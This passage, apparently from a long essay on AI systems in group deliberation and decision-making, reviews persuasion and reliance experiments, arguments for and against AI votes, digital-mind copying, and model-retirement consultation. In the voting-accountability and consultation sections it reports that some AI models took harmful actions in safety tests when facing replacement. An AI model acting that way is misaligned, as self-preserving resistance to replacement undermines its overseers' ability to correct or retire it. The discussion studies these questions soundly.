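An agent that never changes its position also cannot respond to a good argument. In their instructions, Anthis and colleagues allow an agent to argue for a new position if the discussion disproves the person's reasons. The agent must present the new position as one the person might hold, and may not claim that the person has changed their mind.

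### Whether people should delegate deliberation at all

In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI should help people deliberate without substituting its judgement for theirs. They would let AI translate, summarise and ask questions that make people reflect, but keep it "at arm's length" from formal democratic decisions. In their view, deliberation is valuable because people change their minds, learn to understand others and have to justify themselves. Someone who sends an agent to deliberate for them gets little of this, and may lose the habit of reasoning independently.

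They also object to AI speaking for people because a community needs to know that its members' statements are genuine. A group of agents can produce any number of sincere-sounding opinions, and readers cannot tell which ones a person has considered.

Enríquez and colleagues are sceptical of delegated votes in general. They cite an experiment on liquid democracy, in which people can lend their votes to others they trust. Delegation did worse than either having everyone vote or letting people abstain. Participants found it hard to judge who would make a good delegate. The same difficulty could affect AI agents, although people can question their own agent before it acts.

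Low and Duys compare being represented by an agent with not taking part at all. A citizens' assembly can include only a few dozen people, and most people hear about the decisions of a tenants' committee or an online community only afterwards. An imperfect agent could bring in views that would otherwise be missing. They accept that people's civic skills might decay, and say they want agents only where including people would cost too much.

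That limit may be hard to keep because an organiser who can consult a thousand agents cheaply has less reason to pay for a meeting of fifty people, even if those people would have come. Delegation would then replace existing participation, and the objections of Enríquez and colleagues would fully apply.

Topic interviews are a partial compromise, because people give their own view on each question before an agent speaks for them. On Habermolt, the opinions that followed these interviews were also the most varied. But interviews take up the attention that delegation is meant to save. At five minutes each, interviews for all 140 of Habermolt's deliberations would take a person nearly twelve hours.

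## How much an AI without a vote influences a group

Aghion and Tirole's model of real authority gives a reason to doubt that a board's voting members will really make the decisions when an AI has an advisory seat. Recent experiments show how far this doubt is justified. The best evidence comes from conversations between an AI and one person, while studies of groups are fewer and smaller.

### Persuading one person at a time

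*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

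In the first two experiments, the AI moved people about 13.9 points further towards the proposal than the neutral chat did. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved them 8.3 points, although they had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points and ordinary online workers 4.7. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

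The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

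Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a committee that votes at the end of a meeting would decide before the effect had time to fade.

### From one listener to a group

In a meeting, unlike in these conversations, another member can challenge a false claim in front of everyone, and the AI has to share the speaking time. Members also know each other, whereas the persuaders in the experiments were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that an AI may have no advantage over someone the listener already trusts. The AI in the experiments also had instructions to argue for one side, which an adviser may not have. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg describes AI's influence on collective decisions as a subject for future work.

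The results apply most directly to an AI that briefs members one by one before a meeting. Suppose four of seven directors oppose a purchase, so an adviser needs to convince only one of them to reverse the result. If each opponent has a 48% chance of switching after talking to an AI, they decide independently, and the three supporters hold firm, the chance that at least one opponent switches is 93%. With a human persuader, at 24% to 34% per director, it is between 67% and 81%. Real directors would probably be harder to move, and some of the participants who switched might have done so anyway.

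### Advice to competing quiz teams

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that took advice from language models in two trivia tournaments. The 23 experienced players formed nine teams of up to three people, and each team chose two AI systems to work with in each round. On the bonus questions, the humans first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw each AI's answer, explanation and confidence score before giving the team's final answer.

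| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Humans' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than they would have by always picking the right AI, so they were not simply copying. But in about half of all cases, they had no answer of their own or little confidence in it, and they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. The AIs therefore largely determined the teams' answers on nearly half of the questions, even though only the humans could submit them.

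Teams that already had the right answer switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, but did so more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on the wrong answer. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one AI was right.

An AI that agreed with the humans could do more harm. When one AI repeated the team's mistake, the team failed to adopt a correct answer 64.5% of the time.

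The tournaments also tested what happens when people take away an AI's right to decide but keep its advice. On another type of question, an AI could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could "mute" an AI to stop this and still see its suggestions on the bonus questions. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs free to answer, though 73% of the mutings came later than would have been ideal.

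The questions deliberately targeted weaknesses of people and AI systems, and the systems used models such as GPT-4.1, which are now outdated.

### Facilitators with no answer of their own

An AI can change a group's decision without recommending anything. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member had facts that the others lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the members needed to pool their information. An AI facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too early. It could not see the candidates' ratings and did not know who was best.

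All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the AI facilitator and in 26 of 46 with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. This is a large improvement, but the measure counts only unanimous choices, and groups with a facilitator were also more likely to be unanimous. Part of the gain may therefore come from members conforming rather than from better individual judgement. Members shared significantly more private facts about the right candidate only when the AI wrote to the whole group.

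*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* studied groups dividing money among charities, a task with no right answer. Across two studies with 879 people, AI facilitators changed the share of the money that went to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. The groups did not agree any more closely than before. These shifts emerged from an exploratory search across nine charities, so some may be due to chance. Participants preferred the discussions with a facilitator, and they trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the AI shifted the money. Groups that are satisfied with an AI facilitator may therefore not notice its influence on their decisions.

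### Telling persuasion from deference

A member who changes her vote after hearing an AI may have judged its reasons, or she may have deferred to it because she assumes it knows best. Her vote alone doesn't show which. One way to find out is to have the AI give some incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A group that judges the reasons should accept correct advice far more often than incorrect advice, while a group that defers will accept both at similar rates.

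*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) used this method with six groups of four students and with 22 students who each worked alone with the AI. The simulated AI answered nine logic puzzles correctly in a row to earn trust, then answered six of the remaining ten incorrectly. The researchers concluded that talking to other people reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance more than the AI did. Six groups are too few to be sure of either result.

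People without colleagues to consult can be very vulnerable to wrong advice. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, in one set of experiments access to AI advice reduced participants' accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised their confidence from 30% to 76%. The share who said "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. The same effect could harm a committee, because a member who admits to not knowing gives the others a reason to postpone the vote or ask for more evidence.

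Another method is to hide whether the advice comes from a human or an AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received arguments from an unidentified "advisor" that was right on either all four practice questions or only two. On the final question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant and argued for a true claim half the time. People are probably judging the content if they accept true claims more often than false ones, and they are deferring to some extent if they accept the same argument more readily from an advisor with a better record. That deference may be sensible, since a good record is also evidence.

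*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) asked people about moral dilemmas after they had received answers from other people or from an AI. When the answers came from other people, 56% of participants' spoken responses differed markedly from what they wrote privately. The figure was 2.6% when an AI gave answers with reasons and 0.8% when it gave answers alone. If this holds in committees, a secret ballot would free members from pressure to agree with their colleagues but would do little to reduce an AI's influence, because members would vote privately for what they had said aloud.

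Participants in that study conformed more when the AI gave reasons, but they may not have weighed those reasons, since a detailed explanation can also make an adviser look competent. In the quiz teams, clear reasoning and a good understanding of the question were the best signs that an AI was right, but players tended to choose explanations that quoted the question or used similar words. When teams discussed whether to revise an answer, they relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and on the AIs' explanations in 4.4%. Much of the AIs' influence on these teams was therefore closer to deference than to persuasion.

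### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest precaution is to record people's judgements before they see the AI's, but this can preserve bad judgements as well as good ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analysed ten sets of decisions by individuals and found that people tended to keep their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong. Its figures imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when the AI was wrong.

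The same paper tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge the case separately, without the person seeing the AI's advice. When they disagree, a second person decides. Compared with ordinary advice, this raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 when the AI was wrong. On these averages, it is the better method if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. It improves accuracy by giving the AI something close to a vote, because the AI's judgement becomes the decision whenever either person agrees with it.

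Asking an AI to argue against the leading option has produced less clear results. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), 12 groups of four, each with a junior member, worked with an AI devil's advocate. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing, but another doubted that the AI was worth the extra effort, and its effect on decisions was subtle. The hiring experiment's facilitator also argued against early favourites, but it did other tasks too, so the experiment does not show that this alone improved accuracy.

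Dissent may help more when it brings new information. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* reports that in the airline experiment with the chatbot Alex, the version that had all the facts consistently recommended the candidate the humans had rejected most strongly. This helped teams move away from their first choices, which may help explain their greater accuracy.

A group could also consult several models. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied individuals who received advice from one, three or five AIs on tasks such as predicting a person's income or whether an offender would reoffend. With three AIs, accuracy usually improved whether or not they agreed. With five, it improved when four agreed but did not change significantly when they split three to two. More opinions can leave people less certain without making them more accurate. As in the jury calculations, agreement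 between models is weak evidence that they are right if they make the same mistakes.

An AI can instead offer reasons or questions without a recommendation. The hiring experiment is the best evidence that this can make a group more accurate, since the unscored AI reviews at AAAI-26 did not settle the question. For individuals, the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compared ordinary AI advice with advice that encouraged reflection, in a trial with 3,793 adults. Whether AI reduced people's biases depended on how it gave its advice and on the bias involved.

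The debating experiments showed that limiting the AI's speed and message length reduces its influence, but they did not test whether this leads to better decisions. Shorter messages leave less room for true claims as well as false ones. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people to be accurate reduced the loss of accuracy caused by AI advice from about 17 percentage points to 11, but it did not make them significantly more willing to admit that they did not know.

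### When groups ignore good advice

A group that resists its AI adviser may be rejecting good advice. Suppose a committee and its AI give opposite answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The table shows how many the committee gets right under each of four ways of responding to the AI.

| How the committee responds | AI right on 70 | AI right on 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 30 | 50 |
| Follows 80% of its advice, right or wrong | 62 | 50 |
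| Follows 60% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice | 69 | 75 |
| Always follows the AI | 70 | 50 |

If the AI is right on 70 of the questions, the committee that keeps the most control does worst by far. The committee that is good at spotting errors does slightly worse than one that always follows the AI, because it also rejects a lot of good advice. It does better than the obedient committee when the AI is less reliable. Knowing how much influence the AI has is therefore not enough to judge whether an advisory arrangement works.

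People sometimes reject AI advice for poor reasons. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, participants were less willing to adopt a suggestion if they believed it came from an AI partner, though this reluctance weakened when AIs made up more of the group. Expertise doesn't reliably help people judge how much to trust an AI. Among the quiz teams, some of the strongest players trusted the AIs too little and some of the weakest trusted them too much, while teams of middling skill came closest to the right level of trust.

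The quiz teams did improve with practice. When their two AIs disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. They could learn quickly because they saw how their AIs performed round after round. But a board that approves an acquisition may wait years to find out whether its adviser was right, and will rarely learn what would have happened if it had ignored the advice.

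## Whether an AI should ever hold a vote

The quiz teams showed that an AI adviser can shape a decision without voting, so giving it a vote may change fewer results than people expect. But a vote, unlike advice, counts even if it persuades nobody. Laws that reserve board seats for human beings, such as those that make SKAI's position doubtful, settle the question only until a legislature changes them. In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks under what conditions an AI should have voting power in politics, starting from the reasons for giving votes to people.

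### Why anyone gets a vote

The table sets out five common reasons and how a present-day AI fares on each.

| Ground for a vote | Human example | Present-day AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A doctor on a panel that approves medicines | Strong on many factual questions |
| Being affected | Residents near a planned airport | Uncertain, because it may have no interests |
| Being bound by the result | Citizens who must obey a new law | Weak, because no court can fine or imprison it |
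| Equal standing | Every adult citizen, however well informed | No recognised claim |
| Answerability | Directors whom shareholders can remove and sue | Its owners can remove it, but nobody can sue it |

Few voters meet all five conditions. A citizen does not have to be competent, and because the ballot is secret, she answers to nobody for her choice, but she has to live under the laws that result. A company director does not have to be affected by a decision, and a personal stake may bar her from voting, but she answers for how she votes. Jurors are harder to place because they do not serve the sentence or suffer for a wrong verdict, though they live under the same law that they apply to the accused.

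Most voters either live with the result of a vote or answer for it. A present-day AI does neither, which is a more serious objection to giving it a vote than any doubt about its intelligence.

### Whether accuracy earns a vote

The argument from competence is that a member who is right more often should have more say, which is why the AI got a heavier vote in the jury calculation. Lebrun points out that people already accept AI decisions in aviation safety and medical diagnosis, where mistakes can kill, and sees no reason to rule out politics in advance. An AI can process more information than a human voter and may avoid some human biases.

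Many political questions lack the agreed test of success that aviation and medicine have. Suppose a town has €20 million to spend on either a flood wall or a care home. An AI forecasts, correctly, that the wall would prevent one serious flood in 50 years and that the home would provide care for 80 people at a time. Two councillors could accept both forecasts and still vote differently, because they disagree about how much a flood matters compared with decent care in old age. No later event would show which of them was right. The AI's forecasting record is therefore no guide to how it should vote.

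A supporter of AI votes could answer that political decisions also contain factual questions, which voters often get wrong. The council could address this by agreeing to be bound by the AI's flood forecast while keeping the choice between the wall and the home for itself. The AI would then hold a narrow decision right, and the council could check its forecasts against what happened. This division may be hard to maintain, though, because someone must first define a "serious" flood, and a broad definition favours the wall.

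If better judgement earned an AI a vote, it would also earn an economist more votes than a cleaner, which most supporters of the argument from competence would not want. Democracies give each of them one vote. On questions with a right answer, a group that listens well can benefit from the AI's knowledge without giving it a vote. The argument is most convincing when a group keeps ignoring good advice, as some of the quiz teams' strongest players did.

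Lebrun lists several objections that might outweigh an AI's competence. One is manipulation, because a trick that changes one model's vote could work in every body that uses the same model, whereas somebody who bribes a councillor has to start again with the next one. Another is that AI systems do not recognise all groups of people equally well, so their mistakes might repeatedly harm the same groups. A third is that technical answers could become a way to avoid public argument.

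### Who answers for an AI's vote

Lebrun also considers the requirement that people be able to demand reasons from those who hold power and to take that power back. At first sight, an AI seems to do well on this requirement, because it can explain its vote at any length and its owner can replace it overnight, without waiting for the next election.

A language model's explanation of its vote may not describe what produced the vote. The threat of removal is also a doubtful safeguard. A politician who might lose office has a reason to behave well, but an AI might be indifferent to losing its seat or react badly to the prospect. Anthropic's policy *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that, in safety tests, some of the company's Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

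A person could be held accountable for the AI's votes instead. Suppose a city makes an official liable for how its AI votes. She would reasonably want the power to overrule it. If the city gives her that power, the vote is really hers, but otherwise she is liable for decisions she could not prevent.

### Whether an AI has standing even to speak

Some objections to an AI's vote also apply to its voice. In the workshop draft *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) argues that an AI cannot be a full partner in democratic deliberation, however good its arguments. He imagines a best case, Citibot, which is publicly owned, free to use and at least as good at deliberating as people are. It is also patient, well informed and able to make sense of an angry or rambling speech.

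Pressly observes that a king who discusses taxes with an adviser is deliberating about politics, but not democratically. Democratic deliberation takes place between equals, and equality requires more than politeness and good reasoning. Two citizens can each imagine having been born in the other's position, which helps them take each other's reasons as seriously as their own, but nobody could have been born a computer program. A user and Citibot also have unequal power over the conversation, since the user can summon and delete Citibot but Citibot cannot do the same to the user.

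Citibot's legal position also differs from a citizen's. On this view, citizens may demand reasons from one another because the state will enforce the outcome against all of them. State officials could modify or destroy Citibot but not punish it. Citizens also have to go on living alongside each other. Someone who walks away from an argument in the street knows the other person is still there, talking to other people, whereas closing an app ends the encounter.

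The worth of an argument does not depend on who makes it. If an AI notices that a flood plan relies on out-of-date rainfall figures, the plan is just as flawed as if the mayor had noticed. This is a good reason to let an AI contribute arguments that people can check, but a weaker reason to listen to claims they cannot check, because they then have to judge the speaker's honesty and record.

The reply is also compatible with much of Pressly's position. A council can use Citibot's correction without owing Citibot a hearing, just as it can act on an anonymous letter. The reply does not support giving an AI a vote, because the vote would count without any human first judging the AI's reasons.

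Pressly is wary of using AI even as an aid or a practice partner. People who get used to a patient, well-informed machine may find their neighbours slow and unreasonable, and lose the habit of putting up with them. They may also grow ruder, because a machine doesn't end the conversation when they insult it. As evidence that people could lose skills, he cites an MIT study in which students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to examine its output critically. He assumes something similar would happen in political discussion.

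Pressly concedes that these dangers are unlikely to be catastrophic, and that in some experiments AI moderators made people more tolerant of opposing views. But he questions whether that tolerance extends to the people who hold those views, outside the moderated discussion. His worry about habits applies to any regular use of an AI adviser, while his argument about equality is narrower because it mainly concerns citizens. A company board that wants an AI's analysis, for example, is not claiming that the AI is a fellow citizen.

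### An AI with interests of its own

Pressly regards AI systems as tools. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, consider what people would owe to an AI whose life could go well or badly. Their main example is Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, built from scans of thousands of volunteers. In the story, the science of consciousness gives strong reason to think she has experiences. A fictional company, OpenMind, tests and alters her until she is safe and useful, then sells access to many copies.

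Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, including disenfranchisement. She is subject to laws, social norms and economic rules, but she cannot vote, own property or freely enter into contracts. OpenMind also prevents her from developing political views, in case they annoy customers. A rational being with the abilities of a human adult has a significant interest in having a say over arrangements that affect her, so Bradley and Saad conclude that it is plausibly wrong to give her none.

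Emma's case weakens two of Pressly's points. OpenMind can delete her or rewrite her beliefs, so its decisions bind her more tightly than the threat of prison binds most citizens. And because her mind comes from human brains, it is easier to imagine being in her place. The two sides disagree mainly about whether deletion can be bad for the thing deleted. It probably can be for Emma and cannot be for a spreadsheet, but nobody knows exactly where current language models fall.

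Bradley and Saad think even a 1% chance that Emma's interests are comparable to a human's would oblige OpenMind to justify how it treats her. They extend the argument to near-future AI systems with some markers of consciousness. Such a small chance makes a weaker case for a vote than for protection from harm. If the AI turns out to have no interests, protecting it will have wasted money, but giving it a vote will have taken some control from people who do have interests.

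A vote might not even help Emma. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief, so her ballot would reflect what the company had allowed her to think. To make the vote her own, OpenMind would have to let her form and revise her values freely, which its safety measures are designed to prevent.

Votes for AI systems could also give companies a bad incentive. Bradley and Saad warn that if signs of moral status bring legal protection, AI systems may acquire those signs simply to gain the protection. The incentive would be stronger if the reward were a share of political power, and a company that controlled how its systems voted would have it too.

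### When one voter can become a million

Computer programs are easy to copy, which creates a problem that human electorates do not have. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked what would happen to "one person, one vote" if people could be copied repeatedly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss mass-produced minds whose claims to resources and influence might be stronger than any human's.

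Suppose a town has 10,000 human voters and gives every AI mind a vote. A company that runs 10,001 copies of one AI there could outvote all the humans. The town could make the copies share one vote, but copies that have worked in different places for years may want different things. The company could also get around this rule by training slightly different minds and claiming a vote for each.

Alternatively, the town could reserve 90% of the voting power for humans and leave 10% for AI systems, however many there are. With a million AI voters, each human vote would weigh as much as 900 AI votes. If the AI voters had the same moral standing as people, this would effectively disenfranchise them. The town can have any two of equal votes for every mind, freedom to make copies and a secure human majority, but not all three. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and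 Society*, caution that current human norms may not always be appropriate for digital minds.

The problem is smaller on a committee, which can fix the number of seats. But a committee that gave five seats to copies of one model would in effect count one judgement five times.

### Consulting an AI about its own treatment

People can hear an AI on matters that affect it without deciding whether it deserves a vote, much as planning authorities often invite objections from residents and then make the decision themselves. Anthropic has adopted a limited version of this for models it retires. It has committed to interviewing each model about its development and use, and to recording any preferences about future models. It has not committed to acting on those preferences. It has also promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least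 as long as the company exists.

In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had become attached to particular models. In response, the company wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

The first model to go through the full process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Staff suggested a blog, and the model agreed. They planned to review its essays but post them unedited for at least three months, keeping a veto they meant to use rarely. Anthropic still does not promise to always follow models' preferences, but it thinks doing so is worthwhile at least when the burden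 is small.

These requests were easy to grant, so they do not show how the company would respond if a model asked it to delay a profitable product. The interviews may also misrepresent a model's preferences. Anthropic accepts that the context, the model's trust in the company and its confidence that the interview is genuine can all bias the answers. The company also sees training models to view retirement more positively as part of the solution to their harmful behaviour in tests. A model might therefore accept retirement calmly because it was trained to, much as OpenMind could train Emma to agree to her own treatment.

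*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, lists "several Claude models" among its authors. This credit does not show how much the models influenced the text. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status (Fortune, 2026).

Consultation makes sense under that uncertainty, because little is lost if the models have no interests, and it may reveal something important if they do. It may also make AI systems safer, since the harmful actions in the tests came from models that had no other recourse. But Bradley and Saad doubt that representation inside one company could ever be enough for a being like Emma. An officer at OpenMind who defended her interests would have no power over the laws, markets and governments that also affect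 her.

### Speaking for future people and nature

An AI with no interests of its own might still speak for those who cannot attend. *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) proposes using generative AI to represent future generations, animals and the natural environment. As an early example, it describes a London exhibition by the conservation charity WWF in which an AI narrated possible futures for the British environment.

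In their examples, an AI with voice alone might model how a growing city would damage local ecosystems and recommend ways to limit the harm, but people would make the decision. An AI with voice and decision rights might sit on a wildlife conservation board, propose ways to protect threatened species and vote on how to spend the money.

It is hard to say who could authorise an AI to speak for future people or animals. A Habermolt user can instruct her agent, review what it writes and dismiss it, but people not yet born and animals can do none of these things. An AI that speaks for them has to be a trustee rather than a delegate, because they have expressed no preferences for it to follow. Somebody must therefore first decide what is good for them.

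An AI that speaks for wildlife has to choose between wolves and the deer they eat, and one that speaks for the people of 2090 has to guess whether they would prefer a cooler climate or a richer economy. These are not technical questions, and expressing a guess eloquently does not make it more reliable.

Scheuermann and Aristidou propose that stakeholders and subject experts decide which rights the AI receives, and that experts such as biologists check its output for bias. This identifies people who can answer for the AI, but they are living people with their own views, and the future stakeholders have no part in choosing them.

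Human advocates for future generations also have to guess at the interests they represent, so this uncertainty is a better reason to let an AI speak but not vote than to leave those interests out. Board members can question an AI's account of what salmon need, or hear from a second AI with different assumptions. If the AI also has a vote, its guess could settle an evenly split decision. There is also no obvious number of votes to give it. Future people may vastly outnumber the living, so votes in proportion to population would leave the living with almost no control, and any smaller share would be arbitrary.

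The case is different for living people who are seldom heard, because they can choose their own representatives. Pressly mentions a proposal by Nicholas Croce to give AI agents seats in assemblies on behalf of socially marginalised groups. An AI seat that these groups did not ask for could become an excuse for not inviting their members.

### What the public thinks

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested whether AI would discourage people from taking part in a discussion. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods, then surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany in February 2025. They used quotas for age, gender, region and education to make the sample resemble the adult population.

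Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or selecting participants. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI tools and three to people. After each description, respondents rated how interested they thought they would be in taking part in such a session. The share of answers above the middle of the scale fell from 47.4% when people did the task to 40.0% when AI did it. The share who expected a good-quality deliberation fell from 56.9% to 47.5%.

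Of the 761 people who had shown little or no interest in at least one AI session, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. Interest dropped more among people who saw greater risks in AI, and less among those who saw more benefits or tended to attribute human qualities to it.

The respondents only read descriptions, so some might change their minds after trying a real system. None of the tasks gave the AI a vote, and giving it one might put off more people. If people who distrust AI stay away from the deliberation, the participants will be more favourable to AI than the public is, and may be more willing to give it further powers.

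In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI governance, asked more directly about decisions. It surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries through the online recruitment service Prolific. The participants were mostly urban and digitally engaged, and 67% were under 35, so the project does not treat them as representative of any country.

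In its summary, the project reports that 36.6% of respondents agreed that "AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives", but it does not give the full wording of the question. Agreement may partly reflect a low opinion of politicians, and it is not the same as wanting an AI to decide. Asked how they would most like their community to handle decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they make the decision, 8.4% chose a human who decides on their behalf, and 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf.

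The participants similarly distinguished voice from attendance. While 26.6% would be comfortable letting an AI represent their arguments, only 9.5% would send one to a meeting in their place. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

Most of these people, then, do not think accuracy is enough to give an AI a decision right over such matters. One of the most widely shared explanations was that "we humans are the ones affected", while the AI is "not affected at all". That is a good reason to deny a vote to a system with no interests, but the same principle would support giving a vote to an AI like Emma, if such an AI ever existed.

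## The arrangements compared, and the rules each one needs

About half of the people surveyed in the Global Dialogues wanted an AI to inform a decision that humans would make, but very different arrangements could fit that description. The table compares the six cases. The column for IHC's Aiden also represents the UAE Cabinet's adviser, because the government has published too little about that adviser to fill a separate column.

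| | AESER | Aiden | SKAI | AAAI-26 reviewer | Habermas Machine | Habermolt agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaks for** | Itself | Itself | Itself | Itself | The group | One user |
| **May say** | Rankings, reasons and questions | Analysis and recommendations | Reports and an opinion on each item | Criticism, with no score or recommendation | Draft group statements | A short opinion |
| **Proposes** | Its own ranking | Recommends, with no known right to move a motion | No known right | No | Every option | Statements, alongside other agents |
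| **Votes** | One vote of three | No | One vote of eight | No | No, but it predicts members' rankings | Ranks statements for its user |
| **Speaks when** | After members score the essays alone | During meetings and between them | Before or at the vote | After the human reviewers' first reviews | After members write opinions or critiques | At any time, on the user's schedule |
| **Controlled by** | Researchers | IHC and its in-house developer | The fund, through unnamed operators | Conference organisers | Its developers | The user, within the site's instructions |
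| **How its rights end** | With the study | IHC can dismiss it | The government can remove it | Organisers can delete a review or end the scheme | The organiser can stop using it | The user can withdraw its opinion or its permission |

The row on voting is a poor guide to how much control each AI has. The Habermas Machine has no vote but writes every option. SKAI has a vote, but it has probably never decided an outcome. The last row shows that the people who decide alongside an AI can rarely dismiss it. IHC's board can presumably dismiss Aiden, since it approved the appointment, but SKAI's fellow directors cannot dismiss SKAI. A Habermolt user can withdraw her own agent but not the agents that outvote it.

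The table leaves out the power to run a meeting, which none of the six systems held in a live discussion. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that manages the speaking queue and the agenda for groups of 8 to 15 people, with no human moderator. It also privately encourages quiet members to speak and can suggest the arguments the group has discussed least. More than 30,000 people had used it by the end of 2025. In a Finnish trial the paper cites, opinions shifted by similar amounts on the platform, in a video call with a human moderator and in person. The trial is reassuring about the platform as a whole, but a designer could still try to steer a group toward a particular result by choosing which arguments the platform suggests.

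### Combinations that none of the cases tried

A group could let an AI vote on technical questions only. People would still choose between competing values, as they would with a binding flood forecast. The likely failure is that the technical vote settles the whole matter. Members who expect the AI to agree with them also have a reason to call as much of the dispute technical as they can.

On a body with an even number of people, an AI vote that only breaks ties has the same effect as an equal vote, though it sounds more modest. With six human voters, an AI's ordinary vote changes the outcome only when they split three to three, which is also when a tie-breaker would vote. With seven people, the two powers differ. A tie-breaker can vote only if someone is absent or abstains, while an ordinary eighth vote can turn a four-to-three majority into a tie and so defeat the motion.

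An AI tie-breaker ends deadlock and can never defeat a human majority. But it votes only when people are evenly divided, and they may be divided over values, where the AI's accuracy does not help. A faction that knows how the AI is likely to vote could also create a tie by calling the vote while an opponent is away.

A power to delay but not block would suit an AI that notices a mistake shortly before a vote. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year. An AI might be allowed to impose a two-week pause, during which the group has to answer its objection in writing. If a pause costs a city €50,000 and one in ten prevents a €2 million mistake, the average pause saves four times what it costs. The power fails when time is short, because a two-week delay amounts to a veto if a builder's offer expires in ten days. It would also do little good if the AI objected to everything,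 since members would learn to wait out the pause without reading its reasons.

The fourth option is authority within fixed limits, which did better than either listening or free delegation in the flood-barrier model. For example, an AI could order repairs to a city's pumps for up to €50,000 at a time, leaving the council to concentrate on larger decisions. The likely failure is that small decisions add up. Ten €45,000 orders for the same pumping station would each be within the limit but together cost €450,000, so the council would also need to cap the total.

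### One flood defence under three arrangements

Suppose a seven-member city council must choose between a wall, a movable barrier and a restored wetland. All the members prefer any of these to no defence, but they rank the three differently.

| Councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Wall | Barrier | Wetland |
| Two | Wetland | Barrier | Wall |
| Two | Barrier | Wetland | Wall |

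If the council compares the options in pairs, the barrier wins. It beats the wall by four votes to three and the wetland by five to two.

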